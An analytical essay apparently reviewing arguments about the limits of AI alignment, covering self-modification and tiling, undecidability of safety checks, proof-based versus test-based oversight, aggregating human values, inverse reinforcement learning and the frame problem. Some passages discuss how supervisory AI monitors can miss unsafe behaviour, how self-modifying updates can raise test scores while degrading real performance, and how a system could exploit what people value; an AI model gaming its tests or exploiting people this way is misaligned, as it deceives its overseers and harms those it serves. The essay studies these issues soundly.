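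*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner, called a logical inductor, must set prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. If it kept undervaluing an easily recognised class of theorems, a trader could keep buying those shares and collecting profits as proofs came in. The inductor therefore learns to recognise such theorems long before it could prove them one by one.

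A logical inductor also trusts its future self. Roughly, if it learns that it will later be more than 90% confident in a statement, it becomes at least 90% confident now, without knowing the reasons. If A reasoned this way, it could trust its later judgments about safety.

The word "roughly" is needed because of sentences like "tomorrow you will give this sentence a probability below 90%". Someone who learns that tomorrow's probability will be above 90% should conclude that the sentence is false, not that it is probably true. The theorem avoids this paradox by letting the reasoner see its future probabilities only with limited precision.

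The guarantees concern the long run. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, acknowledges that the known algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, may take a very long time to become reliable, and does not make decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor would still meet the definition if someone ruined all its beliefs on the 23rd day. A robot that can rewrite itself may need only one day of bad beliefs to make a harmful change to itself.

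In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study "tiling", in which an agent has no incentive to change some of its properties, so those properties repeat over time like tiles on a floor. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent needs to know how it will choose its later actions, but it does not need to predict what they will be.

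The assumptions are demanding. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and must not force further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its best later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the last assumption. If the agent's estimate falls short by at most ε, its preference for any self-modification is also at most ε, and under further conditions the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. But the average error can be small even when the agent makes a rare large mistake, and a bad rewrite may be permanent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also drops exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor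 over a limited period.

Even perfect tiling would only preserve the goals a system already has. A robot whose goal was to lock the guests in would have no reason to change that goal either.

### Self-modification as a function on programs

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether an outside algorithm could do the checking. He represents self-modification as a computable function Φ, which takes a program's code x and returns the code of its next version, Φ(x). A step preserves safety if x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe.

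Suppose the next version's behavior depends only on the current version's behavior, not on how its code is written. Then whether the rewriting step Φ preserves a program's safety is a semantic property of that program. If Φ preserves safety for some programs and not for others, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ preserves its safety. Gumbau Mezquita describes this as Rice's theorem "one level up".

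He concludes that no algorithm can take a system known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe. This does not follow, because the theorem covers all programs, including unsafe ones. In his own example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and Φ deletes every answer except the one to input 0. The only undecidable question is whether the current version is safe. Anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict that the next will be unsafe.

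His conclusion does hold for some other kinds of self-modification. Imagine a family of robots that all behave perfectly today. After tonight's update, each will run a program it carries and lock the guests in if that program ever stops. No algorithm can decide for every such robot whether the update is safe. As with the earlier undecidability results, engineers can avoid building these robots.

A system can keep changing and still have a lasting certificate of safety. Suppose the butler rewrites its breakfast routine every night, but no update can alter a filter that blocks every command to lock a guest's door. Engineers can prove once that no future version will lock anyone in. This contradicts Gumbau Mezquita's claim that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have such a certificate. He accepts that restricting Φ can avoid his theorem, though the system loses some capacity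 for self-improvement. He claims that it would then no longer be general, but this depends on his definition of AGI, which includes unrestricted self-modification. People are generally intelligent without being able to rewrite their brains at will.

Since he grants that an algorithm can verify any one fixed, finite system, engineers could check each version in turn. He objects that they cannot check a new version before the change, when they have to decide whether to allow it. But Φ is computable, so they can produce the new version's code without running it and check it while the old version keeps running. Their difficulty is that checking a large system may take too much computation to be practical.

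### Does the supervisor have to be an AGI?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that using another AI to help check an AGI only moves the problem. A supervisor weaker than the AGI can monitor only part of its behaviour, and the AGI could become unsafe in the rest. A supervisor that can represent everything the AGI might do must be able to run any program, and he concludes that it must be an AGI itself. It then needs its own supervisor, and so on, which leaves the last supervisor in the chain uncertified.

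But being able to run any program doesn't make a system generally intelligent, since ordinary programming languages provide that ability too. The theorem also assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, but engineers could keep theirs fixed. The argument against weak supervisors applies only to those that just watch what the AGI does on a limited set of inputs. A small, fixed proof checker can instead check a proof that covers every input, even if it took an AGI to find it.

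Gumbau Mezquita's argument is more convincing when the supervisor is an AI model that judges another model's outputs without a proof, because a weak supervisor may miss something and a strong one may itself need checking.

### How much capability does a proof requirement cost?

Engineers could require an AI to prove that a new version of itself is acceptable before switching to it. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a system, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It rewrites its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it expects to achieve its goals.

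*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that any such system misses infinitely many improvements. A computer can work through every possible proof and so list every update that is provably an improvement. But it cannot list every improvement, because an old program may fail by running forever, and no algorithm can list all the programs that do.

A checker can reject infinitely many improvements without holding the AI back much. One that rejected every update containing the comment "hello" would do so, but the AI could delete the comment and resubmit the update. The AI loses little as long as some other update with a proof is about as good. Engineers could also require proof only that an update is safe, and use tests to check whether it is an improvement. A wrong test result might then give the hotel a slower butler, but the proof would still rule out a dangerous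 one.

Relying on tests for everything is riskier. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the test score while lowering real performance. In a version with ten tasks, the initial program solves all ten, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, the program scores 5 but can solve only five tasks. The example involves no deception, and an occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

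Developers of self-improving agents rely on tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code and favour changes that raise their scores on programming benchmarks. The researchers find that an agent's score can be a poor guide to how much further it can improve itself.

How much a proof requirement limits an AI depends on what the AI is changing. An agent might be able to improve its software tools under such a requirement. But nobody can yet verify a large language model, so an AI that needed a proof for every change to its weights could hardly learn.

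One compromise is to keep part of the system fixed and let the rest change. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about Demski's research, suggests that an AI could become very powerful even with a "fixed meta level", a part of its learning algorithm that never changes. This might avoid the Löbian obstacle, because the AI would never have to approve a replacement for that part. But a fixed safeguard can block only the harms that its designers specified.

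## Whether human values can be specified or learned

Most of the formal results so far assume that a computable judge function can evaluate an AI's outputs. Some critics doubt that any such function could capture human values. They argue that moral judgement doesn't follow a finite set of principles, that different people's preferences don't combine into one consistent ranking, or that behaviour doesn't reveal what people want. If they are right, researchers could prove that an AI satisfies its judge function and still not know whether it is aligned.

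### Moral judgement without a rulebook

Suppose the hotel owner forbids the robot butler to tell anyone a guest's room number. The rule works until paramedics ask where the guest with chest pains is. The owner adds an exception for emergencies, but then a guest's jealous ex-husband phones and invents an emergency to get the room number. The philosopher John McDowell argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that adding exceptions can never complete a moral code, because anyone who follows one mechanically, however subtle it is, will sometimes reach an answer that seems wrong.

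On McDowell's account, a kind person decides what to do by noticing which fact about a situation matters, rather than by deducing it from principles. If a friend is in trouble on the evening of a party, she may see his trouble as the fact that matters and skip the party. She doesn't need a ranking that always puts friends above parties.

Jonathan Dancy goes further in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, arguing that the same fact can be a reason for an action in one case and against it in another. The fact that an action is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it for someone protesting against an unjust law. Dancy thinks reasons for belief work the same way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe it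 is blue.

The drug example also shows why Dancy's point does not rule out codification. "Believe your eyes, unless you have taken the drug, in which case swap red and blue" is a good rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), defenders of moral principles similarly reply that the circumstances that change the force of a reason may themselves follow a pattern. To answer them, Dancy's side has to show that the list of exceptions never ends.

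Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser have used uncodifiability against autonomous weapons. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) sets out their argument in three steps:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

The first premise is the weak point. Programmers give computers exact instructions, but these can be instructions for learning from examples, in which case nobody has to write down moral principles.

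### No list of rules, or no computable function

The claim that moral judgement is not codifiable can mean that no list of principles short enough for people to use captures it, or that no finite list does, however long. The argument against a judge function depends on the premise that no computable function gives the right verdicts, and neither reading implies that premise.

Both sides of the debate about moral principles usually accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If so, a complete non-moral description of a situation determines the moral verdict, which means there is a function from descriptions to verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither side counts this function as a moral principle, because it may be a huge list of cases, full of irrelevant details, that explains nothing. Someone can therefore reject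 all moral principles and still accept that the function exists.

A function can exist without being computable, as the halting problem shows. But the judge function is computable if it only has to deal with inputs and outputs up to some maximum length and each combination has a right verdict. There are then finitely many combinations, so a program could look up each verdict in a table. The table would be far too large for anyone to write, but computability only requires that such a program exist. Within these limits, critics can argue only that every program for the function is too long or too hard to find.

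McDowell's own argument does not show that moral judgement is uncomputable either. He borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, but then continues with 1004, 1008. The pupil's earlier answers were compatible with this continuation. McDowell concludes that people agree on how to continue because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, not because a rule operates mechanically in their minds. This may be a deep point about understanding, but the argument applies equally to adding 2, which a very short program can do, so it cannot show that a task is beyond algorithms.

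In *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, Seo and Thorson claim that an extended version of the Church-Turing thesis applies to people. If so, human moral judgement is an algorithmic process, whether or not anyone can state its principles. Someone who denies this needs an argument about minds in general, not just evidence that moral codes are difficult to write.

### Unique situations

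Graff (2024) argues that a rule-based machine would fail because many morally relevant facts are unique. Suppose an elderly patient refuses his medicine and a healthcare robot has to decide whether to alert his family. The right decision depends on how capable he is of deciding for himself and on whether his relatives are caring or overbearing. Telling the robot to call only relatives who show "appropriate concern" doesn't help much, because people show concern through their tone of voice, how often they visit and countless other things.

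This is a good reason to expect handwritten rules to fail. But a program can respond sensibly to a situation that has never occurred before, as chess programs do whenever they choose a move in a new position. The robot's more serious problem is that it may lack information about the family's history. A nurse on her first day has the same problem and can solve it by asking.

Graff accepts that machines may still be feasible in limited areas of public morality that depend less on personal relationships. Even where moral judgement matters greatly, a machine without it may do less harm than a person. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a weapon with no moral judgement that picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that the weapon would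 still not act for the right reasons. That may be a reason not to use the weapon, but it does not show that the weapon is misaligned if alignment concerns what a system pursues and does.

### Combining what different people want

Even if one person's values were easy to state, an AI that serves many people would need some way to combine their preferences. Suppose three guests have to choose the evening's entertainment, and they rank the options like this:

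- Ana prefers karaoke to the quiz, and the quiz to the film.
- Ben prefers the quiz to the film, and the film to karaoke.
- Cleo prefers the film to karaoke, and karaoke to the quiz.

The butler tries to follow the majority. Ana and Cleo prefer karaoke to the quiz, Ana and Ben prefer the quiz to the film, and Ben and Cleo prefer the film to karaoke. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority has no favourite, although each guest's ranking is consistent.

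The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this is not just a fault of majority voting. Suppose a method has to turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Arrow's theorem is that no such method meets all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
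- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The theorem applies to people as much as to machines. A human manager who asked the three guests for their rankings would face the same cycle, as committees and parliaments do. The exemption claim, one of the four premises, therefore fails. Hotels still entertain their guests, for example by having them take turns or by drawing lots, so serving a group reasonably well does not require meeting all of Arrow's conditions.

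The theorem also depends on the kind of information that the method receives. Rankings don't show how strongly anyone feels. Suppose the guests instead give scores from 0 to 10:

| Guest | Karaoke | Quiz | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Cleo | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 11 |

These scores fit the same rankings, but now the quiz clearly wins. This works only if a point from one guest means as much as a point from another. Guests who know the method can also exaggerate their scores. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) thinks that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because they may be able to compare people's scores in this way.

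A judge function may only need to separate acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, not rank them. For example, it could accept karaoke, the quiz and the film but reject a plan to lock the guests in their rooms. An AI with this judge function would not satisfy everyone's first preference, but it could still be safe.

### Ranking whole futures

Eckersley is more worried about theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different people. These theorems allow precise comparisons of how well off people are, so scores provide no escape. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, shows that four attractive judgements contradict one another. Imagine four futures, with numbers for how good people's lives are:

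- Small: a million people at 100.
- Mixed: the same million at 101, plus a vast number of others at 1, whose lives are barely worth living.
- Equal: as many people as in Mixed, all at 2.
- Equal-plus: the same number of people, all at 3.

Mixed seems no worse than Small, since the original million are better off and the extra lives are worth living. If there are enough extra people, Equal seems at least as good as Mixed, because it removes the inequality and almost everyone gains. Equal-plus is better than Equal, since everyone is better off. But many people also think Small is at least as good as Equal-plus, because no number of barely worthwhile lives makes up for losing a million excellent ones. Together, these judgements imply that Small is better than itself.

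An AI that ranks all possible futures therefore has to violate at least one of these judgements. Eckersley argues that letting it learn the ranking from people doesn't help, because people's choices between pairs of futures can contain the same contradiction. Replacing the AI with officials who follow a fixed formula doesn't help either. His examples include the measure that Britain's National Health Service uses to compare treatments, which counts the years of life each treatment saves, weighted by their quality.

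Eckersley's remedy is to give AI systems uncertain objectives, for instance by letting them treat some pairs of futures as incomparable. In the example, an AI has to do this for at least two of the four comparisons, because any three of the judgements together imply the opposite of the fourth.

Another way is to spread the AI's confidence over several complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 100%. At least one judgement therefore has at least a 25% chance of being violated. For a contradiction between n judgements, this minimum is 1/n.

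The AI still has to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could ask for supervision, look for a clearly better option, choose at random or do nothing, but he concedes that none of these is ideal. Even doing nothing affects the future. He conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would usually let other agents keep their power, whereas agents certain of an open-ended goal would nearly always take it away. He does not prove this, and an AI could be unsure which future is best but confident that more power would help it bring about any of them.

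People haven't resolved these contradictions either, and that doesn't obviously make them misaligned with themselves. The theorems rule out a complete ranking that respects all these intuitions. A butler doesn't need such a ranking, but an AGI that planned the size of future populations might, which is a reason not to have an AGI do that planning.

### Working out what people want from what they do

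If people can't write down their values, an AI might infer them from behaviour. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. They usually assume that people act rationally, apart from random mistakes, so that their actions show what they want. But people also make systematic mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods.

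An AI that allows for such mistakes has to infer both what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the first the reward function R and the second the planner p. Together they must produce the person's policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so that p(R) = π.

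Suppose a guest eats a second dessert every night and complains about it every morning. His friends would probably say that he likes dessert, cares about his health and has little self-control. But the AI could also explain everything he does in these ways:

- He is perfectly rational. R gives 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, and p picks the action with the highest reward. He wants the dessert, and he wants to complain.
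- He is perfectly anti-rational. R gives −1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, and p picks the action with the lowest reward. He hates everything he does and always does it.
- He is indifferent. R gives 0 to everything, and p produces the same behaviour whatever R is.

All three fit his behaviour exactly, so watching him for longer cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows his whole policy, including what he would do in situations that never arise. Even then, any reward function is compatible with the policy, given a suitable planner. Whatever the AI does to help him, its shortfall under some of these reward functions is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

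When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations each add only a few lines to that program, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.

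The friends' explanation probably requires a longer program, because it must also include details of the guest's biases that cannot be inferred from his behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. They do show that, for any reasonable programming language, reversing both the planner and the reward function hardly changes the program's length. The AI therefore cannot use simplicity even to decide whether to give the guest what he wants or the exact opposite.

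### Where people get their assumptions

People face the same problem, since nobody can observe another person's reward function. Yet we constantly judge what others want and when they are being foolish, and our judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not derive from observation alone. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

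People presumably get these assumptions partly from evolution and partly from their upbringing, and there is no obvious reason machines couldn't get them in similar ways. Engineers can write assumptions into a program, and some have tried assuming that people are roughly rational and then adjusting the planner to fit their systematic mistakes. The theorem rules out learning values from behaviour without any such assumptions, but people cannot do that either.

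Language can supply much of the rest. The guest might say, "I wish I had stopped at one." Talking is behaviour too, and an AI that thinks he is anti-rational could take the remark to mean the opposite. But if the AI assumes that people usually mean what they say, it has an enormous amount of evidence about what they want and regret.

In some cases, it could also help to observe the person's reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in the game with a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. She may want the money and think the odds are good. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and infer from his confidence that he has the unlikely hand. She acts the same way in both cases but reasons differently, so someone who could observe her reasoning and knew what its parts meant could tell which she wanted.

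Assumptions can be wrong, and they differ between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that the order of questions affects how people report their own values. An AI can also influence the behaviour it learns from. If it shows people manipulative advertisements, it may conclude from their purchases that they love the product. Developers therefore have to decide which judgements to treat as evidence of people's values, and they can't settle this by collecting more data.

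### Learning moral judgement from examples

Machine learning offers a way to avoid writing explicit rules. A neural network is a computable function, but its weights need not correspond to any principles that a person could state. In 2006, Marcello Guarini trained a small network on the moral intuitions of 60 college students. Graff reports that it could then judge new examples with some accuracy. Dancy himself had suggested that neural networks might suit a morality without principles.

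Language models have come much closer to matching people's moral judgments. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a 2025 study, Dillion and other colleagues asked Americans to rate moral advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. The participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

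Neither result shows that a model would make a reliable judge function. A high correlation with average ratings can hide disagreement among people, and people can prefer advice that is wrong. The model may also have learned how people respond to familiar scenarios without learning which details matter. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested this by slightly rewording moral scenarios in ways that greatly changed their meaning. People's ratings shifted much more than the models' did.

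*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) describes another weakness. The researchers gave several models 22 dilemmas and compared the answers with those of 285 people, a representative sample of Americans. When the best overall result conflicted with a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a follow-up experiment, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might say no when asked whether to report a colleague, and also when asked whether to stay silent.

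Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, and newer ones may do better. People are imperfect judges too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* notes that even professional philosophers judge hypothetical cases differently depending on the order in which they read them. The models' failures still matter for a judge function, because an AI that searches for outputs its judge will accept may find the cases where the judge is wrong.

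Graff accepts that a trained network could in principle do the right thing often enough, but doubts that people could ever tell. Tiny changes to a picture of a panda, invisible to people, can make an image classifier label it a gibbon. A moral classifier might have similar blind spots. When we judge a person's moral competence, Graff argues, we also consider the reasons they give and how they respond to correction, and these signs are informative because we share a biology and an upbringing. (Whether meaning itself requires a living body is a separate dispute.)

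People can now ask a language model for its reasons and explain its mistakes to it, which was impossible with Guarini's network. But a model trained on human writing can produce good reasons whether or not they explain its verdict, so its fluent answers are weaker evidence than a person's would be. Graff has identified a problem of verification, but has not shown that a network cannot learn the right verdicts.

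### Knowing what people value and acting on it

McDowell holds that virtue is a form of knowledge, and considers the objection that someone could see a situation exactly as a kind person does and still not act kindly. Following Aristotle, he replies that such a person doesn't see it quite as the kind person does, because a contrary desire clouds their view. If he is right, anyone with full moral knowledge acts on it.

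But McDowell means something more demanding than predicting moral judgements. A con artist may know precisely what his victims value, whom they trust and what would hurt them, and use this knowledge to rob them. A robot butler could likewise predict every guest's wishes and use its predictions to get larger tips. It would pass any test that only measured how well it knew what the guests wanted.

Evidence that language models have learned a lot about human values weakens the claim that nobody can specify those values for a machine. This knowledge helps with outer alignment, because developers can use one model to judge another's outputs. It helps much less with inner alignment, because a model can learn what people value without having that as its goal. Experiments are needed to find out whether training can also instil that goal and whether it would carry over to new situations.

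## Relevance and meaning as limits on algorithms

A robot butler with the goal of serving its guests would still have to notice which facts about a situation are relevant to what they want. Some philosophers and biologists argue that no algorithm can do this, because picking out what matters has to happen before there is a problem for an algorithm to solve. They also argue that nothing can matter to an algorithm. Their argument grew out of a technical puzzle that AI researchers encountered in the 1960s.

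### The frame problem

Suppose the butler has to wheel a breakfast trolley from the kitchen to room 12. Its program contains facts about the hotel, written as logical statements, and a rule that after the butler wheels the trolley to a room, the trolley is in that room. The butler can deduce where the trolley will be, but not that the kitchen walls will still be white or that the front door will still be locked, because the rule covers only the trolley. The programmer could add a statement for everything that each action leaves unchanged, but with 100 actions and 1,000 facts this could take nearly 100,000 statements. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969.

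Logicians eventually found good ways around it. The basic idea is a default assumption that every fact stays as it was unless the program can infer that an action changed it. The programmer then only has to describe changes.

The butler still has to work out which changes matter. Suppose the hotel cat is asleep on the trolley's lower shelf, and the guest in room 12 is allergic to cats. The butler has both facts in its memory but doesn't connect them, so it delivers the cat with the breakfast. The programmer therefore makes it work out all the consequences of an action before acting. It deduces that the wheels will turn 200 times, that the kitchen will contain one fewer teapot, and so on, while the breakfast goes cold. Finally, the programmer tells it to ignore irrelevant consequences. The butler now examines each consequence and labels it irrelevant, which also takes too long. The philosopher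 Daniel Dennett told a similar story in 1984, with a bomb instead of a cat.

A human butler would just lift the cat off. Philosophers usually use "the frame problem" to mean this harder puzzle of how anyone finds the few relevant facts without first considering all the irrelevant ones.

### From Dreyfus to relevance realization

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI research in 1965, thought that programs built from facts and rules would never solve this puzzle. A rule for picking out relevant facts works only in some circumstances, so the program needs another rule to recognise those circumstances, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and skills. A situation strikes them as inviting or threatening before they reason about it. In 1992 he accepted that neural networks don't need handwritten rules, but he doubted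 that they would generalise from examples as people do unless they shared our needs, emotions and kind of body.

In 2012 the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, with Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards, set out a theory of "relevance realization", the ability to pick out what matters before anyone has posed a well-defined problem. They argued that there can be no general theory of which things are relevant, because relevant things have no property in common, just as no single trait makes an animal fit in every environment. But biologists can still explain how natural selection produces fitness, and Vervaeke and his colleagues hoped to explain relevance in a similar way. They proposed that the mind balances strategies that compete with each other. For example, a butler carrying tea has to keep adjusting the balance between concentrating on not spilling it and looking around for obstacles.

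A computer could run such a process. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Vervaeke co-wrote, claims that no algorithm can realize relevance.

### Large worlds and small worlds

Jaeger and colleagues borrow the terms "large world" and "small world" from the statistician Leonard Savage. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Organisms live in a large world, where clues are scarce or misleading and most problems are ill-defined.
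2. An algorithm works in a small world, where someone has already defined the possible situations, actions and goals.
3. To use an algorithm in a large world, something must first turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one.
4. No algorithm can do this.
5. Organisms do it all the time.
6. Organisms therefore do something that no algorithm can do.

Their main argument for this limit is another regress. To find the best way of defining a problem, an algorithm needs a set of possible definitions to search through. Choosing that set is another problem that needs defining, and so on. They add that nobody can list in advance every feature of the world that might matter.

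Jaeger and colleagues explain the organisms' success by the way living things maintain themselves. The enzymes in a cell keep its metabolism going, and the metabolism produces new enzymes. The cell also builds the membrane that holds it together. If this activity stops, the cell dies. They conclude that every organism has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to keep itself going. Things around it can therefore be good or bad for it, as sugar and poison are for a bacterium. An algorithm doesn't produce or maintain itself, so on their view nothing is good or bad for it, and it never faces the problem of relevance.

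### How a bacterium avoids the regress

A bacterium swims towards sugar without first searching through possible definitions of its problem. Jaeger and colleagues describe this behaviour as a habit that evolved through trial and error over many generations. Evolution does stop the regress, because natural selection doesn't need to define the problem of feeding to favour bacteria that feed well.

But algorithms can stop the regress in the same way. The bacterium's habit is easy to program: keep going while the sugar concentration rises, and otherwise turn in a random direction. Developers also train neural networks by a kind of trial and error. When a language model processes a description of the trolley, the cat and the allergy, it calculates for each word how much every earlier word should contribute, rather than going through the consequences one by one. Training has adjusted these calculations,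 step by step, in whatever direction improved the model's predictions. The model may still overlook the cat, but it doesn't need a rule for choosing rules, and each calculation finishes.

Jaeger and colleagues discuss predictive processing, a computational theory of this kind in which the brain gives more weight to signals that help it reduce its prediction errors. They accept that such models have had impressive success, but object that something must first determine which signals the brain monitors. Evolution did this for bacteria by giving them only certain receptors. It is unclear why engineers and training could not do the same for an algorithm.

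They also object that a learning algorithm's goal comes from outside. This is true, but it is separate from the regress argument, which was supposed to show that an algorithm cannot find what is relevant to a goal, whoever the goal belongs to.

The small world of an algorithm may also be less confining than it sounds. A typewriter's maker chooses its keys in advance, but not the novels people can write on it. Similarly, a camera gives a network a fixed grid of numbers, but anything the camera could record is some arrangement of numbers in that grid.

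### Can a computer simulate a cell?

Jaeger and colleagues also rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that every algorithmic model of an organism must be incomplete. But in 2009, Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed Rosen's own model of a living system in Church's lambda calculus, which is equivalent to Turing machines. Jaeger and colleagues accept this result but reply that a program only calculates, whereas the parts of a cell physically build one another.

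That difference is real, and for some purposes decisive, since a simulated stomach can't digest food. But a simulated chess player can win a real game, and deciding what to pay attention to seems more like choosing a chess move than like digesting food.

Jaeger and colleagues intend their account of life to be fully compatible with the known laws of physics. So if the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis is true, a computer could simulate a cell, or a human butler, to any chosen accuracy, including what the butler notices. They reject the thesis and offer living organisms as a counterexample. But organisms are a counterexample only if they do something uncomputable, which the argument was supposed to establish. They also point out that Turing was describing human clerks, but this only removes a bad argument for the thesis.

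Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in a 2023 book that AGI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human nervous system. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) replies that they show at most a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, and that a perfect model may be unnecessary or even unhelpful.

The biologist Michael Levin, whom Jaeger and colleagues single out as an opponent, rejects the sharp line between organisms and machines. Levin (2026) argues in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* that both have abilities that our formal models do not capture and that only experiments can reveal.

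### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make the argument more concrete in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. A screwdriver can tighten screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can power a car, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts. Roli and colleagues claim that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and that one use does not follow from another. Someone who knows that an engine block makes a good paperweight can't deduce that it cracks coconuts.

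They argue that a planning program can find only those uses for objects that follow from the facts and rules in its original description of the world, so it cannot improvise as a person does when plugging a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape. They compare the program's world to Lego bricks, which fit together only in predetermined ways. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can combine the bricks in ways that nobody could list.

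They concede that a program could discover the coconut trick if it knew that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. This concession greatly weakens the argument. None of these facts is a use of an engine block, and a person who had never seen the trick would probably think of it by relying on the same knowledge. A program that knew enough about shapes and materials could likewise find uses that its programmers had never imagined, and could work out what happens to Lego bricks when someone cuts them.

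More generally, an algorithm may be able to find new members of a collection that it cannot list completely. No algorithm can list every truth of arithmetic without listing some falsehoods too, but programs still prove new theorems. People cannot list all the uses of a screwdriver either. The exemption claim requires that there be uses that people can find and algorithms cannot, and Roli and colleagues don't identify any.

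They add that learning from examples would not help, because someone must already have the categories "raven" and "black" to conclude from many sightings that all ravens are black. But a neural network that learns from photographs starts with neither category. It receives only numbers for brightness and colour, and can develop its own detectors for feathers and beaks. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, answers that such patterns were already in the data, hidden from human observers. In that sense, though, the pattern of a raven was also in the light that reached a child's eyes before she learned to recognise ravens. Finding a hidden pattern can be an achievement even if the data completely determine it, as can finding the prime factors of a huge number.

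### Schlereth's infinite choice barrier

Schlereth (2025) combines results from several fields to try to turn these limits into a theorem, the infinite choice barrier. Schlereth argues that AGI is mathematically impossible because an algorithm cannot get outside its own frame, the concepts and rules it uses to represent a problem.

One argument is that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide from within whether its frame is adequate. As with alignment, undecidability rules out only a test that works in every case. A system could still notice that a particular frame is failing, for example because its predictions keep going wrong. Rice's theorem also can't show that no algorithm has a given ability, because it applies only to properties that some programs have.

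Schlereth also uses a theorem of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined the complexity of a text as the length of the shortest program that prints it. Chaitin proved that every consistent formal system of a suitable kind has a complexity limit, and that the system cannot prove that any particular text exceeds it. Schlereth concludes that algorithms cannot recognise insights that go beyond their frame. But a revolutionary idea need not be complex. The equations of special relativity fit on a page, and physicists came to accept them because they agreed with experiments, not because someone had proved that they were complex.

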